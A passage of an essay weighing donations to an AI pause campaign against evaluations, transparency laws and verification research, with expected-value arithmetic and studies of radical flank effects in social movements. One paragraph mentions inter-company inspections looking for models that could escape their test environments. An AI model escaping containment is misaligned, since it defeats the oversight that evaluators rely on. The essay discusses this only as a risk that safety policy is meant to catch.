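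Some advocates would go much further. Carlsmith cites a 2024 post saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI both believed people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. MIRI (2025) describes its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence, from broad plans to small details. In the break-even rule, someone with this view would put the value of safety research near zero and the value of a long pause very high, so almost any added chance of a pause would justify giving up that research. Carlsmith accepts that this follows if only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity, but doesn't think anyone should be confident that only such a ban can.

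Others would rather work on evaluations, compute monitoring and transparency laws. Stein-Perlman leaned towards this work in 2023, and much of the political money now goes to it. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the total came in ten days. That $20 million is over thirty times what PauseAI had spent since 2023. A reporting law would reduce risk much less than a pause, but a campaign can change its chances of passing far more. If such a law cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and $1 million made it 3 points more likely to pass, the money would reduce risk by 0.006 points in expectation. This is slightly more than the 0.005 points from safety research. To match it, pause work would have to raise the chance of a pause by 0.12 points.

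### Work that is useful with or without a pause

A donor can avoid part of this choice by funding work that would help whether or not a pause happens, such as verification research. Governments would need secure chips and reliable monitoring to enforce a pause, but they could also use them to enforce export controls. Companies could use some of the same technology to protect their models from theft.

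Evaluators inside AI companies can catch a dangerous model today, and they would already be familiar with the companies if a government ordered a halt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies. According to Manifund, the inspectors would look for security problems before release, such as models that could escape from their test environments. Reports of such problems help engineers fix them, and could also serve as the warning that triggers a conditional pause.

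If $1 million of verification research removes 0.003 percentage points of risk even without a pause, then under the break-even rule it needs to remove only another 0.002 points by making a pause more likely. That takes an increase of 0.04 points in the chance of a pause, less than half of what a campaign with no side benefits would need.

Some of this work would also help a pause to end. Carlsmith wants any agreement to include a way to approve further development once it is safe, so someone has to read the evidence of safety. A national regulator can do this and keep the company's secrets. An international body would employ people from rival countries, who might learn how to build the model from the documents meant to show that it is safe. A method for checking such evidence without revealing it would be valuable to an ordinary regulator too.

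A government can have excellent monitoring equipment and still never order a halt. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but wanted more public support, which research on chips would not have given her. They argue that an organised group of voters worried about AI would help any serious safety policy, including ones well short of a pause. ControlAI's work in Britain is some evidence for this. It helped draft an amendment, proposed by one of its supporters in Parliament, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. That power would be useful even without a ban, though the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza wrote about it.

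### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Campaigners often say that asking for a pause makes smaller measures look reasonable. Their critics reply that it makes everyone who is worried about AI look foolish. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects and have found evidence for each.

In a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate organisations rose as radical groups became more prominent. Some white donors seem to have decided that the moderates were worth supporting. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. In both cases, other things were changing at the same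 time, so the radical groups may not have caused all of the increase in support.

Experiments can separate the causes better. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described imaginary animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. A radical group made the moderate one more popular, but only when the radicals used extreme tactics such as destroying property. A more extreme agenda alone did not have this effect. PauseAI has a demanding agenda but rejects violence and law-breaking. If the result holds for AI, a peaceful call for a pause won't do much to make a transparency law look moderate.

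In other experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads reduced support for the movement using them. A group campaigning for a pause could therefore help its moderate allies with such tactics but damage its own cause. These studies measured donations and opinions, not whether legislation passed.

The complaints about PauseAI also mostly concern its behaviour. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* says that "juvenile stunts" and protesters calling Altman and Amodei evil make AI safety advocates look less serious. Several groups share the name, so the public may blame one for what another does. A commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told PauseAI that no number of disclaimers about PauseAI US would change this. Da Rui and Fournes say their protests are meant to show how many people care, and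 that they won't work with groups they expect to encourage violence.

In the same discussion, a commenter called Tsvi passed on a worry that more skilled political operators would take over the public anger that campaigners had built up. AI companies might, for example, create a sham safety body that stopped their competitors but exempted their own research. Tsvi still favoured campaigning, and another commenter asked whether such a body would be worse than no regulation. It could be, if the exempted companies became harder to regulate afterwards.

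Campaigners who behave badly may lose funding before they lose votes. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund have said they don't want to recommend grants for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Tallinn, one of the two donors in the fund's main 2026 round, lists speed limits and off-switches among his priorities, so a pause group that loses this funder will not easily find a more sympathetic one.
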